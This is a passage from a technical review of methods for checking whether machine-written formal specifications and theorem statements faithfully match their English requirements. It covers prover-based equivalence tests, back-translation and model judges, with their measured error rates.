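A candidate fails one of these tests when the test finds no acceptable proof in at least one direction, which doesn't show that the candidate differs from the reference. Zhang and colleagues show how often statements that are probably faithful can fail. They used an adapted version of BEq to compare each of 40 expert-confirmed formalizations from their agent with other versions of the same statement that their two model judges had passed.

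| Pairs | Certified by BEq | No result |
|---|---|---|
| Same form after normalization | 46 | 0 |
| Different forms | 67 | 70 |
| All | 113 of 183 (61.7%) | 70 of 183 (38.3%) |

`exact?` found 105 of the 113 proofs, and a language model with eight attempts per proof found the other 8. In the audit that supplied the 40 formalizations, the expert confirmed 67 of the 70 formalizations that both judges had passed. If the same rate held here, about 8 of the 183 comparison statements would be unfaithful, so most of the 70 pairs without a result would be false alarms. The rate may differ somewhat because the comparison statements came from versions of the agent with different tools.

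More computing time may not help. Li and colleagues increased SemantEq-Eval's total processor time nearly ninefold on 407 equivalent pairs, and it passed only three more. Many of the pairs it missed need a step the search can't take, such as constructing a new mathematical object or proving an equivalence the library lacks.

A language model can take those steps, so Li and colleagues wrote a second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, to check proofs from any source. In their best prompt, they told GPT-5.6 Sol to derive every part of one statement from the other and to use library facts only for rewording. The audit certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%), compared with 266 for SemantEq-Eval and 245 for BEq+. Most of the 77 pairs it missed (57) had a proof that compiled but broke the audit's rules for acceptable proofs in at least one direction, and the other 20 lacked a working proof.

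The audit also certified none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs in both directions, but this is partly because its verdicts influenced which labels were reviewed. Li and colleagues reviewed the labels of at least 88 of these pairs partly because the audit had failed to certify the pairs. The 45 pairs that the model "proved" under the unrestricted prompt still show that compilation alone is a poor test. A fair estimate of the audit's false passes would need pairs that people had labelled without seeing its verdicts.

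Reading a refused proof can show how two statements differ. One exercise in the set concerns the centre of a group, the elements that commute with every other element. The reference states that the centre of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centres, while the candidate states that the two are equal as sets. The audit refused GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the candidate, which introduced the reference but never used it, and finished with a library theorem that gives the equality directly.

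Other refusals result from differences that many people would ignore. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions on the positive real numbers that satisfy certain conditions. The reference restricts the functions to positive numbers, while the candidate uses functions on all real numbers and lists positivity among the conditions that characterize a solution. A handwritten proof shows that the statements are logically equivalent, but Li and colleagues count them as different because the candidate also claims that every solution is positive. When they moved positivity into the hypotheses, the audit certified both directions. An evaluator who considers the original difference harmless should count this refusal as a false alarm.

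### Comparing systems by their scores

A test that rejects many faithful statements can still rank systems correctly if it rejects about the same share of each system's faithful statements. Poiroux and colleagues compared BEq+ scores with human accuracy for 65 combinations of model and method. The Pearson correlation with human accuracy was 0.974 for BEq+ and 0.655 for the compile rate. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between BEq+ and human accuracy was 0.872, which means that BEq+ and the human reviewers ranked roughly 94% of pairs of systems in the same order.

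*DRIFT* (2025), which evaluates a method for writing formal statements, cites these correlations to justify using BEq+ in place of human review. The correlations support comparisons between systems whose scores are far apart, but they are weaker evidence for the size of a difference. The table gives some of Poiroux and colleagues' results. "Sampling" means drawing 50 candidates, discarding those that don't compile, and keeping the one most similar to the others.

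| System | Accuracy by human review | BEq+ score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B, one attempt | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama3 8B, sampling | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llemma 7B, one attempt | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Llemma 7B, sampling | 29.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 31.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o, sampling | 45.1% | 23.4% |

The six systems rank in the same order in both columns, but the gains from sampling differ. Sampling raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.1 points and its BEq+ score by only 4.9. For Llemma, the gains were 18.4 and 11.4 points. Judged by BEq+ alone, sampling would seem to help Llemma more than twice as much as GPT-4o, although their accuracy gains are fairly close.

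The reason is that recall varies between systems. If false passes are rare, a system's score is approximately

$$\text{score} \approx \text{recall} \times \text{share of faithful statements}.$$

With sampling, BEq+ passed the equivalent of about 61% of Llemma's faithful statements but only 52% of GPT-4o's. Differences of this size can reverse a close ranking. For example, a system with 33% faithful statements scores about 20% if the test's recall is 61%, while a system with 37% faithful statements scores about 19% if the recall is 52%.

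A system that writes in the same style as the reference therefore has an advantage, as does one whose faithful statements are mostly short. The models in the table are also old, and their accuracy ranges from 3% to 45%. A high correlation is easier to achieve across that range than among strong systems with similar accuracy. Before relying on a small difference in scores, an evaluator should have people read a random sample of each system's failures.

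Scores are comparable only if the prover and its settings are the same. On the 407 equivalent pairs, BEq+'s recall was 61.4% on an older version of Lean and 60.2% on a newer one. Changing the prover made a much larger difference for SemantEq, whose recall on the same pairs was 65.4% with the search and 81.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

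## Translating the specification back into English

Usually nobody has written a reference specification to compare a generated one with. An evaluator who has only the English requirement can instead use *back-translation*, which turns the specification back into English and compares the two English texts. Models are fairly good at translating in this direction. According to Amster and colleagues, researchers noticed in 2022 that Codex, an early coding model, translated the proof assistant Isabelle's language into English far more reliably than it translated English into Isabelle.

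### A description written without the requirement

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, makes two model calls. The first model receives the specification, with any definitions needed to read it, and describes the specification's guarantees in plain English. The second model, the judge, receives this description and the requirement but not the specification. It decides whether the two texts express the same guarantee and names any difference it finds.

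One Dafny example is a method called `remove_front`, which should remove the front element of array `a` and return the rest as `c`. Its contract is:

`requires a.Length > 0`
`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

A Dafny slice excludes its upper bound, so for `[1,2,3,4]` the contract requires `[1,2,3]` instead of the correct `[2,3,4]`, which is `a[1..]`. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the output as the elements from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`, which it explained meant all elements except the last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared that description with the requirement and reported that the contract removes an element from the wrong end. The explanation mattered because many readers would take the index range alone to mean the whole array.

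The first model must not see the requirement, because its description might then reflect the requirement rather than the contract. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, the share of unfaithful specifications that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the language. The share of faithful ones that passed stayed the same or rose.

### Earlier round trips

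Lean Workbook, a 2024 collection of formal mathematics problems, used back-translation as a filter. A model translated each formal statement into English, and a model then judged whether the translation posed the same problem as the original. In the same year, Zenan Li and colleagues replaced that judgment with a comparison of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To choose among several candidate formalizations, they combined this similarity with agreement among the candidates. Used alone, embedding similarity has the same weakness as BLEU, because it can stay high after a small change that alters the meaning.

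*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses back-translation as part of a larger consistency check on a Dafny program, its contract and its *docstring*, the English description that serves as the requirement. In one of the six checks, Dafny verifies the program against the contract. Each of the other five regenerates one of the three items from another and compares the result with the original. To check the contract against the docstring, GPT-4 writes three descriptions of the contract, and a separate call checks whether any of them matches the docstring. In the reverse check, GPT-4 writes a new contract from the docstring, and Dafny must prove it equivalent to the original.

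The table shows how many of 60 textbook programs failed each check. With ten attempts, a program passes if any attempt succeeds.

| Programs | Contract to English, one attempt | Contract to English, ten attempts | English to contract, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct originals | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Docstring altered | 42 | 34 | 57 |
| Contract weakened | 24 | 13 | 60 |
| Contract and docstring weakened | 24 | 4 | 44 |
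| Contract and program altered | 42 | 27 | 60 |

Back-translation passed every original but caught only 40% to 70% of each altered class in one attempt. Repeating it caught fewer, because extra attempts can only add passes. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information as long as the two texts didn't contradict each other. A contract that is too weak usually differs from the requirement in this way. The fourth row needs some caution, since a weakened contract may actually match its weakened docstring.

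The reverse check caught far more errors, but it also rejected 9 correct programs, mainly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. All six checks together passed 45 of the 60 originals, or 52 with ten attempts, and none of the 240 altered versions. On 33 programs from another dataset, Clover accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were wrong. Most of this strictness comes from the other checks, so Clover's lack of false acceptances is not evidence that back-translation alone is reliable.

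### Matching clause by clause

To catch omissions, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) has the judge list the clauses of the requirement and of the description and check that each clause has a counterpart in the other text. The judge gives a score from −1 for a serious contradiction to 1 for a perfect match. A specification passes if its average score over eight runs is at least 0.6.

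One example is a Java method that inserts an element into a list. If the index is valid, the element must end up at that index. One candidate specification covered only indices smaller than the list's old size, so it left out insertion at the end. The English description made this limit explicit, and the candidate failed with a score of 0.525.

The benefit was small across all candidates. Liu and colleagues report the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful specification scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

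| Method | Judge also sees the code's documentation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, no back-translation | yes | 0.622 |
| Plain back-translation | no | 0.610 |
| Clause by clause | no | 0.618 |
| Clause by clause | yes | 0.659 |

Clause matching by itself raised the score of plain back-translation by less than 0.01, and the documentation added about 0.04. Even the best method ranks a faithful specification below an unfaithful one about a third of the time.

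The full system is more trustworthy, mainly because it withholds bad answers. With Qwen2.5-Coder, 91.6% of the specifications the system returned were correct, compared with 75.0% when the model gave its first answer. On the 416 tasks, the number of correct specifications rose only from 312 to 315, while the number of wrong ones fell from 104 to 29. Clause matching is only one of the filters that withhold bad answers, as the system also runs tests.

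### Formalizing the description again

Comparing English texts always leaves room for judgement. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, avoid it by formalizing the description again and letting an automatic solver compare the two formulas. If $x$ is the requirement, $F$ a formalization step and $D$ a description step, the procedure computes

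$$y = F(x), \qquad x' = D(y), \qquad y' = F(x'),$$

and passes $y$ if the solver proves it equivalent to $y'$. Both formulas must use the same fixed vocabulary, or the solver would have no way to relate them.

Amrollahi and colleagues applied this to 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed. When a rule failed, a model identified the first step that changed the meaning, then redid that step and the ones after it. With Claude in every role, these repairs raised the pass rate to about 85% for both sets of rules.

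This method's weakness is that the solver never compares anything with the requirement. If the second and third steps work perfectly, $y'$ is equivalent to $y$ however badly $y$ misrepresents $x$. For example, if the first step drops a condition, an accurate description will omit it too, and so will the second formula. As models get better at describing and formalizing, a pass therefore reveals less about the first step. Repairing a later step can also turn a failure into a pass without changing the specification. For the traffic rules, Claude blamed a later step in about three quarters of its diagnoses.

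To check the verdicts, one of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were fully faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four had one detail wrong. Most failures in this sample were therefore false alarms. Passing formulas were faithful more often, as expected, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five if the verdicts were unrelated to faithfulness. A small model trained to detect contradictions gives broader but noisier support. After repair, it judged the description to contradict the requirement, or to be unrelated to it, about twice as often for failing rules as for passing ones.

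*ITPEval* (2026) uses a much weaker version, which requires only that the first and second formalizations both pass the proof assistant's checks. Both passed in 36 of roughly 490 Lean attempts, but two formalizations can pass and still state different theorems.

### Controls for edit detection

As in many benchmarks, Clover's faithful examples are all untouched originals, so a judge could score well by noticing signs of editing in the others. Amster and colleagues added *controls*, which are specifications they rewrote without changing the meaning. Some controls add "and true" to a statement or negate it twice, and others merge two postconditions into one. They used Dafny and Lean to prove that the rewrites in those languages were equivalent to the originals. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rewrites that preserve the meaning of any statement.

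The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. Of the 1,854 faithful pairs, 1,029 are controls. The unfaithful theorem statements contain changes such as a negated claim, a different number or "some" in place of "every". In an early version of the experiment, claimcheck's prompts included the name of each example, which leaked how the researchers had made it. The researchers removed this information and discarded the earlier results.

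The table gives the *macro recall*, which is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications that pass and the percentage of unfaithful ones that fail. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50. Sonnet 4.6 is the judge throughout. The "list" contains harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
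| Single call with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer baseline, since claimcheck's judge has the list too. Against it, claimcheck gains 4.2 to 6.0 points.

Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the published rates imply that false alarms fell from about 29% of faithful statements to 13%, but false passes rose from 4% of unfaithful statements to 12%. Someone mainly worried about certifying a wrong theorem there would do better with the single call. On Dafny, both kinds of error became less common.

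Showing the judge the specification as well has roughly the opposite effect. In the three theorem languages, the share of faithful statements that the judge rejected rose by 10 to 12 points. Macro recall fell by less than half that amount, so the judge must also have caught more of the unfaithful statements.

Two further experiments help to explain the gain. In the first, the judge read the specification directly, without the back-translation, and its instructions were otherwise the same. It scored 2.8 to 6.0 points below the version that sees both texts, and in every language it also scored below the single call with the list. The back-translation itself therefore helps, not just the longer prompt. In the second, Amster and colleagues tested whether the list worked as an answer key by removing some of the rewrites used in the controls from it. The scores changed by at most 0.8 points.

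However, the gain depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, back-translation scored 3.6 to 13.1 points higher than the single call with the list. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, the two methods were within a point of each other in every language. This comparison used the version whose judge also sees the specification, so hiding the specification from the judge might still help Gemini. But choosing a better judge helped more than adding a second step, since Gemini's single call with the list scored 92.2 to 95.6 and beat the full claimcheck with Sonnet in all four languages.

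These scores probably overstate how well either method would detect ordinary mistakes in Isabelle and Rocq. Negated statements, which are easy to notice, make up 92% of the unfaithful examples in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. The Lean and Dafny examples have a better mix of errors.

### When the round trip lost

An earlier comparison favoured the direct judge. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on model-written Lean versions of problems from China's university entrance exam, using DeepSeek-V3 in every role and human labels as the standard.

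| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Yu and colleagues take the 50% recall to mean that back-translation missed inconsistencies, but elsewhere they count an unfaithful statement that passes as a false positive. By that definition, 50% recall means that back-translation rejected half of the faithful statements.

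Part of the disagreement with claimcheck may come from the choice of score. For every 100 faithful statements, the direct judge passed all 100, along with about 37 unfaithful ones, while back-translation passed 50 and about 4. F1 doesn't count unfaithful statements that a method correctly rejects, but macro recall does. If the sample had fewer than about 66 unfaithful statements for every 100 faithful ones, back-translation would have had the higher macro recall with the same verdicts.

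Back-translation caused many false alarms in Yu and colleagues' test but reduced them in claimcheck. The strictness of the comparison is a plausible reason for the conflict. Claimcheck's judge has a list of differences to ignore, and Amster and colleagues dropped an earlier instruction to be strict and to prefer reporting a mismatch. Liu and colleagues found that models overreacted to differences in phrasing when asked whether a description was equivalent to the requirement. Amrollahi and colleagues noticed that descriptions tend to be wordier than the original rule, which can make a faithful formula look stricter than it is. Yu and colleagues' test and the claimcheck test also used different models, and one had errors that a model made naturally while the other had errors inserted by rule. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

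### Errors that the description hides

Back-translation can pass an unfaithful specification if the model describing it silently corrects the error. Hiding the requirement makes this less likely, but the specification may still contain clues to it, such as the method name `remove_front` in the array example. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a program from a contract alone, they renamed the method `foo`, and an evaluator could do the same before back-translation. Renaming won't help with a famous theorem, which the model may recognize and describe from memory.

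English can also leave the order of quantifiers ambiguous. For example, the description "$f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$ and some $x$ in $K$" fits both the extreme value theorem and the trivial version with the quantifiers swapped. A judge that knows the theorem will probably read the description as the correct version.

A translation can just as easily omit a formal language's conventions. "If $n - m = 0$, then $n = m$" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for natural numbers in Lean, where subtraction stops at 0. A description that copies the formula without this convention makes the statement look right. The same thing happened with the Java list, where one candidate specification compared the stored element with the inserted one in a way that crashes if the element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing object. The description said only that the two were equal, and the candidate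 got a perfect score of 1. Running the specification on test inputs exposed the fault.

Finally, the description may repeat an ambiguity in the requirement. Liu and colleagues mention the sentence "the red light is on until the blue light comes on", which leaves open whether the red light then goes off. Suppose the author meant that it does, but the formula allows it to stay on. If the model describes the formula with the same sentence, the two texts match and the specification passes. A description that also gave a case the formula allows, such as both lights being on, would reveal the difference.

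## Asking a model to judge the match

An evaluator can also show a model the requirement and the specification together and ask whether they mean the same thing, which is more direct than a round trip through English. This *model judge* needs no tests, reference specification or prover. Its verdict can be wrong, however, so the evaluator has to find out how often it accepts specifications that don't match the requirement and how often it rejects ones that do.

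### What the judge reads and how it grades

Zhang and colleagues published the prompt they used to judge Lean versions of 227 textbook statements. The judge receives the English statement, the Lean code and a note of whether the code compiles. Its instructions are to compare the quantifiers, the logical structure, the main hypotheses and the kinds of object involved, and to ignore the missing proof and harmless differences in encoding. Helper definitions are acceptable unless they replace a real concept with a placeholder such as `True`. The judge returns a short explanation and a grade:

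| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | unrelated to the English statement |
| 1–3 | does not compile, or is clearly wrong |
| 4–6 | compiles, but the meaning differs materially |
| 7–8 | mostly matches, with a noticeable mismatch |
| 9 | very close, with only a tiny mismatch |
| 10 | the meaning matches |

A statement passes if it compiles and two judges from different model families, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each give it a score of at least 9. The cutoff has a large effect on absolute scores. When Zhang and colleagues varied it from 7 to 10, the gap between their agent's compile rate and its pass rate ranged from 24.7 to 37.9 points. The cutoff affected comparisons less, since the agent's three kinds of tool ranked in the same order of usefulness at every cutoff.

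### Grading the parts separately

A single grade doesn't show which part of a specification is wrong, and a judge reading a long statement as a whole may overlook a missing hypothesis. In *Mathesis*, Yu and colleagues introduced LeanScorer, which has a model grade parts of the statement separately and then combines the grades into one score. A statement needs a score of at least 0.6 to pass.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use a more detailed rubric. Their system looks for the first mistake in a proof written in English. It translates individual steps into Lean and tries to prove or refute them, but it counts a Lean result only if a judge considers the translation faithful. The judge lists the premises and conclusions of the original step and grades how well the Lean version preserves each one, from 0 for missing or changed to 1 for the same meaning. The averages are $S_{\text{prem}}$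 and $S_{\text{conc}}$. The judge also grades the statement as a whole on five aspects, whose average is $S_{\text{hol}}$:

- It checks the same step of reasoning.
- It concerns the same mathematical objects.
- Implications, quantifiers and negations run the same way.
- Assumptions and conclusions keep their roles.
- It makes a real mathematical claim, not a vacuous or trivial one.

The final score is

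$$\sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}}.$$

Suppose the claim is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the Lean version omits "greater than 2". One of the two premises is missing, so $S_{\text{prem}}$ is 0.5, while $S_{\text{conc}}$ is 1. If $S_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.95, the score is about 0.67. Because the formula multiplies the parts, a conclusion that scores 0 makes the whole score 0, however well the premises match.

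Two experts checked this judge on 135 statements:

| Experts' verdict | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

Of the statements the judge passed, 89% were faithful, compared with 85% of all 135 statements. It passed 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Six of those 13 were vacuous or trivial, although one of the five aspects is meant to catch such statements. The judge may have missed so many because FaithSieve returns the judge's feedback to the model that writes the Lean statement, which revises the statement until it passes, leaving only errors that the judge can't detect.

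The judge was still useful to the system. When Wang and colleagues relaxed its thresholds, the share of proofs for which FaithSieve gave exactly the right answer fell from 81.4% to 70.9%.

In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) divide statements even more finely. A model links each meaningful phrase of the English to the corresponding Lean code and labels each link faithful or unfaithful. The statement fails if any link is unfaithful. On 460 statements, GPT-6 Astra's verdicts had a macro recall of 93.1%, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements. For statements with two or more defects, that figure was only 4.5%.

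Both results can be true because a judge needs to find only one defect to fail a statement correctly. The missed defects matter when someone uses the judge's report as a list of repairs, since the statement may still be unfaithful after all of them are made. Astra never linked most of the missed defects to anything, so it had more trouble locating errors than assessing them.

Another option is to train a model to score statements. FormalAlign, which Lu and colleagues presented in 2025, trains one model both to write formal statements and to give matching English and formal texts similar internal representations. The trained model then scores new pairs. However, Singh and colleagues found in 2026 that judges trained on the output of older models lose accuracy on the output of newer ones.

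### Checking two judges against people

Zhang and colleagues compared their two-judge rule with human review in three audits. One expert reviewed the first, and the other two audits used the majority verdict of three reviewers. Feng, Kurin and colleagues used the prover Aristotle to compare specifications, but here it writes statements.

| Audit | Passes that people confirmed | Failures that people confirmed |
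|---|---|---|
| Agent: a sample of passing statements | 67 of 70 (95.7%) | – |
| Agent: every compiling statement that failed | – | 54 of 67 (80.6%) |
| Aristotle: a random sample | 44 of 46 (95.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

A pass from these judges is therefore much more reliable than a failure. In one false alarm, the agent used the library's own definitions to state the theorem that every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. All four reviewers accepted the statement, and GPT-5.2 gave it 9, but Gemini gave it 5. The 10 out of 13 figure also overstates the judges' accuracy, because six of the 13 statements failed automatically by not compiling. People confirmed only four of the seven failures that came from the judges themselves.

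On the random sample as a whole, the rule agreed with the human majority on 54 of 59 statements. LeanScorer agreed on 45. But Aristotle's statements were mostly good, which makes agreement easy. The published counts imply that a rule with no judge at all, which passes whatever compiles, would have agreed on 53:

| Rule | Agrees with people | Unfaithful compiling statements it fails | Faithful statements it fails |
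|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling alone | 53 of 59 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 47 |
| Two judges | 54 of 59 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 47 |
| LeanScorer | 45 of 59 | 3 of 6 | 11 of 47 |

LeanScorer did worse mainly because it rejected more of the faithful statements. It ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model than either judge, so the comparison doesn't show whether grading the parts separately helped or hurt.

The audits of the agent are more informative about the judges because the agent made many more errors. Of its 198 compiling statements, the judges passed 131 and failed 67. If 95.7% of the passes were faithful, the agent wrote about 138 faithful statements and 60 unfaithful ones. In that case, the judges failed 13 of the 138 faithful statements and passed about 6 of the 60 unfaithful ones, so both error rates were a little over 9%.

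### When the judged system improves and the judge doesn't

A judge's rejection can be much weaker evidence of a translation error when the judged system is newer than the judge. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling statements by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review attributed only 4 of those rejections to translation errors. GPT-5.2 had passed 83.3% of each model's statements, compared with 20.7% of its own statements written under the same conditions.

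Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, classified each failure, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. The review attributed 32 of the other 50 failures by the newer models to the judge, 11 to a defective textbook statement, and 7 to both. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on 69 failures that people had labelled, where it found 47 of the 57 real errors and cleared 8 of the 12 faithful statements. If the review missed errors at the same rate among the newer models' 54 failures, those failures would contain about five real errors.

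The judge, GPT-5.2, made some clear mistakes, giving equivalent statements different grades. One textbook theorem puts a condition on the space $X$ instead of $Y$ by mistake. Both models translated it literally and produced essentially the same Lean statement, but GPT-5.2 gave one version 10 and the other 4. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 passed one model's version and failed the other's, a Lean proof showed that the two were equivalent. In one of these cases, the texts were identical, but the grades were 10 and 2.

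The judge need not have become any worse for false alarms to take over. Let $e$ be the share of a system's compiling statements that are unfaithful, $f$ the share of faithful statements that the judge fails, and $m$ the share of unfaithful ones that it passes. The share of the judge's failures that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

With $f$ and $m$ both at 10%, close to the rates estimated from the agent, the formula gives:

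| Statements that are unfaithful | Statements that pass | Failures that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 79% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 5% | 86% | 32% |
| 1% | 89% | 8% |

In the last row, 10 of the 1,000 statements are unfaithful, and the judge catches 9 of them. It also wrongly rejects 99 of the 990 faithful ones. Even a perfect system could score no more than 90% with this judge, so the missing ten points would wrongly suggest that the system could improve.

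The measured rates fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 rejected an estimated 7.9% of the agent's faithful statements. For the newer models, the rate was 11% to 12% according to the review's labels, or 7.8% if only the clear judge errors count.

If a judge has the same error rates for every system, its scores still rank the systems correctly, although 10% error rates in both directions shrink each difference by a fifth. But the rates may differ between systems. Four failures concerned textbook statements that are false as written. For three of them, Opus 5.5 added the missing condition, and the judge, GPT-5.2, failed its version but gave Astra's literal translation a 10. For the fourth, the judge failed the literal translation and passed the repair. Opus 5.5 and Astra tied at 83.3%, so such inconsistencies could easily have decided which one ranked higher.

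Asking the judge again didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues requested five more grades for each failed statement, but 37 of the 50 failures that the review had not attributed to translation errors remained failures, and two of the four real errors passed on a majority of the new grades. Counting a failure only if Claude Sonnet 5 agreed worked somewhat better. It kept all four real errors and removed 20 of the false alarms, but real errors still made up only 12% of the failures, up from 7%. An evaluator who keeps an old judge so that scores stay comparable should therefore read a sample of the statements it fails whenever a much stronger system comes out.

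### A judge that passed its own faulty specifications

False passes were the larger problem when Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own Verus specifications for contest problems. The model saw the problem description, a few of the original tests with their Verus versions, and the specification. It then had to classify the specification as correct or incorrect. The comparison covers the 527 specifications that compiled:

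| Judge's verdict | Passed every test | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 310 | 49 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The judge passed 49 of the 191 specifications (25.7%) that got at least one concrete test case wrong. Anyone can confirm these errors by running the tests, unlike a disagreement with another judge. The 26 apparent false alarms are less certain, because the tests may have missed a fault that the judge detected.

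The judge's wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel in the average, so its success rate of 68.1% is close to the 63.8% measured by the tests. That difference might be acceptable for a rough benchmark score. But about one in seven of the specifications that the judge passed had a known fault, so its approval is not enough for someone about to prove a program correct against one of them.

Zhang and colleagues' judges seem to have missed a much smaller share of errors, but the tasks were very different. A contest problem may have a dozen conditions, and a specification that omits one can look complete. GPT-5.3-Codex had also tried to make each specification correct before submitting it, so the remaining errors were ones it had already missed. It is not surprising that it missed many of them again.

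### Shared errors and preference for one's own work

A judge may pass its own faulty specification for either of two reasons. It may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the fault, in which case it would pass the same fault in anyone's work. Or it may show *self-preference*, grading its own output more generously than equally good output from another model. Agarwal and colleagues used only one judge and one author, so their result doesn't distinguish between the two.

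Zhang and colleagues' counts allow a rough check for self-preference because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded statements by both models. The table shows how many statements each judge passed.

| Author | GPT-5.2 passed | Gemini passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 47 | 48 | 0.98 |
| Gemini, one attempt | 62 | 65 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 as agent | 134 | 158 | 0.85 |
| Gemini as agent | 147 | 167 | 0.88 |

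If each judge favoured its own statements, the ratio would be higher for GPT-5.2's statements than for Gemini's. It is slightly higher for single attempts and slightly lower for agents, so the counts show no consistent preference. This is weak evidence because the two models may have made different kinds of error in their statements. A proper test would have both judges grade the same statements from both models and compare the grades with human labels.

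Choosing a judge from another family protects against self-preference but not against shared misunderstandings. Goel et al. and Kim et al. both reported in 2025 that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. If two judges each pass 10% of unfaithful statements and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they make exactly the same errors, 10% will get past both, the same as with one judge.

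The two-judge rule seems to be nearer the second case. Across all the systems, GPT-5.2 passed 1,326 statements, and Gemini also passed 1,309 of them. Most of those statements were faithful, so we should expect the judges to agree often. But in the audit of the agent, about 4% of GPT-5.2's passes were unfaithful. If that rate held for every system, about 55 of the 1,326 statements were unfaithful. Gemini failed only 17 of the 1,326, so it would have missed at least two thirds of the errors that GPT-5.2 missed. Part of the reason is that Gemini passed at least as many statements as GPT-5.2 for every system, and usually more.

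Claude Sonnet 5, from a third family, agreed with the two-judge verdict on 174 of 195 of the agent's statements. This is reassuring about the choice of judges, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three models share. The two judges did share an error on one of Aristotle's statements, about an infinite series. Its hypothesis used a definition from Lean's library that only absolutely convergent series satisfy, but the textbook didn't assume absolute convergence, so the Lean version covered too few series. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers passed the statement, and only a later check with Lean revealed the error.

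### Context that the judge lacks

A statement taken from a textbook often depends on earlier pages. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, seven of the 227 statements lost necessary context when the researchers extracted them. One refers to an interval "as above" that appears nowhere in the statement. The judge still has to choose a grade from 0 to 10, none of which indicates that the answer depends on missing information.

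Feng and colleagues give an example from a linear algebra textbook. An exercise concerns a vector space $V$ but doesn't specify its scalars. Earlier in the book, the author explains that they may be real or complex. The reference statement in ProofNet covers only the complex case. Experts had accepted it, and other experts corrected it when they later revised the benchmark.

To test whether models notice such gaps, Feng and colleagues took 146 statements and withheld the surrounding text and any stated assumptions. For 85 of them, reasonable readings of what remained led to different verdicts, so the right answer was *undecidable*. A model could give this label to any link between the English and the Lean code, and the whole statement then counted as undecidable unless another link was definitely unfaithful.

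GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested but recognized only 28.2% of the undecidable statements. It called 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful. Feng and colleagues also prepared two complete versions of each statement, one with context that made the Lean code faithful and one with context that made it unfaithful. Astra judged 96.9% of the faithful versions and all the unfaithful ones correctly, so poor mathematics doesn't explain its errors on the undecidable statements. For 52 of the 85 statements, it judged both complete versions correctly but gave a definite verdict on the incomplete one in all three runs. It had apparently filled in an assumption without recognizing that another was possible.

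A judge needs the context but may not use it. Even with the full context, Astra failed to link 68.6% of the defects that involved the surrounding material. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 regrade 16 Lean statements that people considered faithful but the two-judge rule had failed. It passed the same 8 with or without the library definitions behind each statement.

Astra's success on the complete versions suggests a better procedure than asking the model whether a requirement is ambiguous. An evaluator who suspects two readings can write out both and ask the model for a verdict under each, though this still depends on the evaluator thinking of the second reading. If the verdicts differ, the requirement as written doesn't determine whether the specification is faithful, and the requirement's author has to choose a reading.

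## Having people check the specification

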